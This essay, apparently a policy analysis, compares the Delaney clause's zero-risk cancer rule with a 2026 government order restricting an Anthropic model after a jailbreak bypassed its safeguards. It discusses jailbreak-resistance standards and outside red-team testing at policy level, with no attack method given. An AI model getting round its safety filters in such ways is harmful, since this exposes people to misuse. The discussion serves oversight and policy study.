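In the 1950s chemists typically measured such traces in parts per million. By the 1980s they could measure many in parts per billion and some in parts per trillion. Suppose an additive leaves one part per million of a carcinogen in food, and eating that food for a lifetime gives a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer. If risk rises in proportion to the dose, one part per trillion gives a chance of 1 in 10 billion. A 1950s laboratory would have reported no carcinogen in food containing one part per trillion, so the food would have been legal. Once a later laboratory could detect the carcinogen, the same food became illegal.

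A rule that allows no jailbreaks has the same difficulty. It is only as strict as the search for them, so a model can go from compliant to non-compliant because someone hired better testers.

In 1962 Congress made an exception for livestock drugs that cause cancer, allowing farmers to use them if an approved test found no residue in the meat. To enforce this limit of zero, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the test should be, and the only sensible way was to choose an acceptable level of risk. In 1973 it proposed a test that could find any residue with a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 100 million. In 1977 it changed this threshold to 1 in a million.

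In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin under the clause, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Within months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It renewed the block repeatedly without changing the clause. Researchers later concluded that the rats had developed tumours in a way that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

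In 1986 the FDA tried to allow trivial risks by approving two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals. The agency estimated a user's lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. If all 240 million Americans then alive had used the orange dye throughout their lives, the chance of even one extra cancer would have been about 1 in 80. The same calculation for the red dye gives about 27 extra cancers.

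Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial. The judges compared them to the 1 in a million lifetime risk from eating, once every 250 days, one peanut with the permitted amount of a mould toxin. They still ruled against the FDA, because Congress had written a rule without exceptions and the agency couldn't add one.

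### The change for pesticides

The clause also applied to some pesticides. If processing food made a pesticide residue more concentrated, the law could treat the residue as an additive. For raw food, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits, so a pesticide could be legal on tomatoes but illegal in ketchup made from them.

In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences used the term "Delaney paradox" for the way the Delaney clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. The committee estimated that applying a single standard of negligible risk to both raw and processed food would remove about 98% of the estimated dietary cancer risk from the 28 pesticides it studied. A less absolute rule would have protected people better because it would have covered the food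 that the zero-risk rule left out.

The EPA then tried to ignore trivial risks in processed food, and in 1992 another appeals court stopped it. That ruling threatened dozens of pesticides and gave farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups a reason to compromise. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. The new law requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure, with extra protection for children. The law doesn't define that standard with a number, but a House committee explained in its report that, for most carcinogens, it should mean a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million.

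The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism that caused the cancer doesn't occur in humans. It had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 but continued to allow it in food.

### Blunt tools and blame

Both cases include all-or-nothing decisions, but a demand for certainty explains only the FDA's well. The Delaney clause left the FDA no intermediate response to a dye with a 1 in 19 billion risk. In the Fable 5 case, officials had few suitable legal powers. In his June 2 executive order, the president had set up voluntary testing and deliberately avoided licensing. Export law let the Commerce Department require licences, but it had no obvious provision for ordering a company to repair a classifier by a set date.

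Even so, the officials had more choice than the FDA did. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that giving customers remote access to software wasn't an export. It now treated such access as an export and required a licence for every foreign person in the world, which had no precedent. A customer with employees in Canada went to court over it. Officials prepared to stretch the law that far could have sought a narrower remedy, such as asking Anthropic to send all computer security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 until it had fixed the problem. The published accounts of the calls mention no such proposal from either side.

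Blame avoidance could explain why officials preferred the wider remedy. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model will cause $1 billion of damage if it stays online, and that withdrawing it will cost users and the developer $50 million. The expected damage is only $10 million, so the public is better off with the model online. But the official doesn't pay the $50 million. If being responsible for a disaster would be more than 100 times as bad for the official as a week of criticism for withdrawing the model, withdrawing it is safer for the official.

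Jassy's warning gave officials more reason to fear being blamed for an attack. Before June 11, an official could have said that nobody knew about the problem, but afterwards several people in the White House knew that Amazon had warned them. People close to Anthropic say the government had approved the release, and if it had, it would have shared the blame.

Officials also talked like people avoiding blame. That motive is plausible, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one official telling Politico that the controls were a "last resort" and that "our hands were tied". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes another saying that Anthropic had come to "every fork in the road and took the wrong fork". But an official who had really run out of options would say much the same. The order was also very public and angered security experts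 and allied governments, which is a strange result if the officials' main aim was to avoid criticism.

The food law gives a clearer example, though it involves Congress rather than the FDA. Members of Congress could stop the saccharin ban without voting to allow carcinogens in food, because they suspended the rule for saccharin and kept it for everything else. The FDA took the blame for proposing a ban that the law seemed to require.

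### Acceptable failure and private bargains

In June, no official said publicly how many bypasses the government would accept, or how serious they could be. Anthropic didn't give a number either. It argued that this bypass was too small to matter, but it had no published limit that officials could use to judge a bypass's size, and its severity scale came later.

The history of the Delaney clause suggests that regulators can be more willing than legislators to state an acceptable risk. The FDA stated one publicly and defended it in court, but lost. Congress avoided setting one in law, first by demanding zero risk and later by leaving the figure of 1 in a million to a committee report. Agency experts may be readier to choose a figure because they have to make the rule work every day, whereas politicians have to defend it to voters.

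Private bargaining best describes the Fable 5 case. For more than two weeks, people from several agencies met Anthropic's staff, and agency heads gradually approved the changes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling safe. Another person called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime". The same approach affected OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list wasn't public and nobody could apply to join it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

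Regulators had much less room to make deals under the Delaney clause, because its wording was plain and outsiders could sue. They looked for legal exceptions and sometimes delayed, as with Red No. 3. An absolute rule is at least predictable, and the public can see when an agency tries to get around it. Officials have much more freedom to make deals when safety is expected but no written rule requires it.

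### What else could explain the Fable 5 order

The order has several possible explanations other than a demand for perfect safeguards. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) describes repeated, vitriolic attacks on the company by administration officials. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order.

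Officials were also losing trust in how Anthropic chose its partners. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and the company then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with it.

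Or officials may have wanted to control access to any model this good at hacking. One told Axios that other models on the market were below Mythos's level, and that future models at that level would have to go through the administration. The limits on GPT-5.6 support this explanation, because the government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch even though the company had better relations with the White House and no public quarrel over a jailbreak. Personal hostility is therefore less convincing as a full explanation, although it may be why Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and OpenAI got a request.

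Amazon's report almost certainly determined when the government acted, but it is harder to know whether the government would have acted without it. If the NSA already wanted controls, a different jailbreak or another disagreement about partners might have prompted them a few weeks later. The Fable 5 case is therefore good evidence of what can happen when officials have no agreed way to judge a failure, but weaker evidence that a near-certain target made them overreact.

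The Delaney clause is a clearer test because judges wrote that the absolute rule had forced the result. But the clause stayed in force for so long because people feared cancer, the science of low doses was uncertain, and the groups that wanted to change the law disagreed about what should replace it.

### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This time, no official had ordered the company to stop. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety measures in step with development.

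Some headlines conflated the pause with Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

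The training delay at least has a review date. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company will decide whether it is satisfied. The release pause depends on an improvement in the filters, but Amodei gave no figure for how much they have to improve. Improvement could also mean either catching more attackers or blocking fewer biologists.

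Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce risk to "precisely zero" but can make it "very small". He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers build and test their models. That is true, but governments can still set a limit on a risk that depends on people's choices, as they do when they set targets for road deaths, which drivers' choices affect.

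Anthropic could end the pause when nobody knows of a jailbreak. But it says somebody will probably find one eventually, and the easiest way to meet that standard would be to search less hard. It could instead require the filters to block 99.9% of a fixed set of attacks. Testers could check that, but the set would include only attacks that somebody had already thought of. Or it could require that a new model give attackers no more help than the models already on sale. That would be closer to what matters, but a careless competitor could loosen the standard by releasing a model that helps attackers more.

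The most useful standard would probably be based on effort. Anthropic would release the model only if a skilled outside team failed to find a universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours. The team would have to be given many more hours for biological weapons than for ordinary scams, and the company would also need to limit how many harmless requests the filters may block.

Someone also has to judge whether the filters are good enough. Amodei wants laws that require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and that put independent evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators and could let them decide, which would be a real sacrifice for a company that had sold shares to the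 public less than two weeks before. Its share price rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors evidently weren't alarmed, but they may have been expecting a short pause.

In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company could apply the same criteria to its own pause by publishing the standard its filters must meet before the results are in. Outsiders could then tell whether the filters had met the standard or Anthropic had lowered it.
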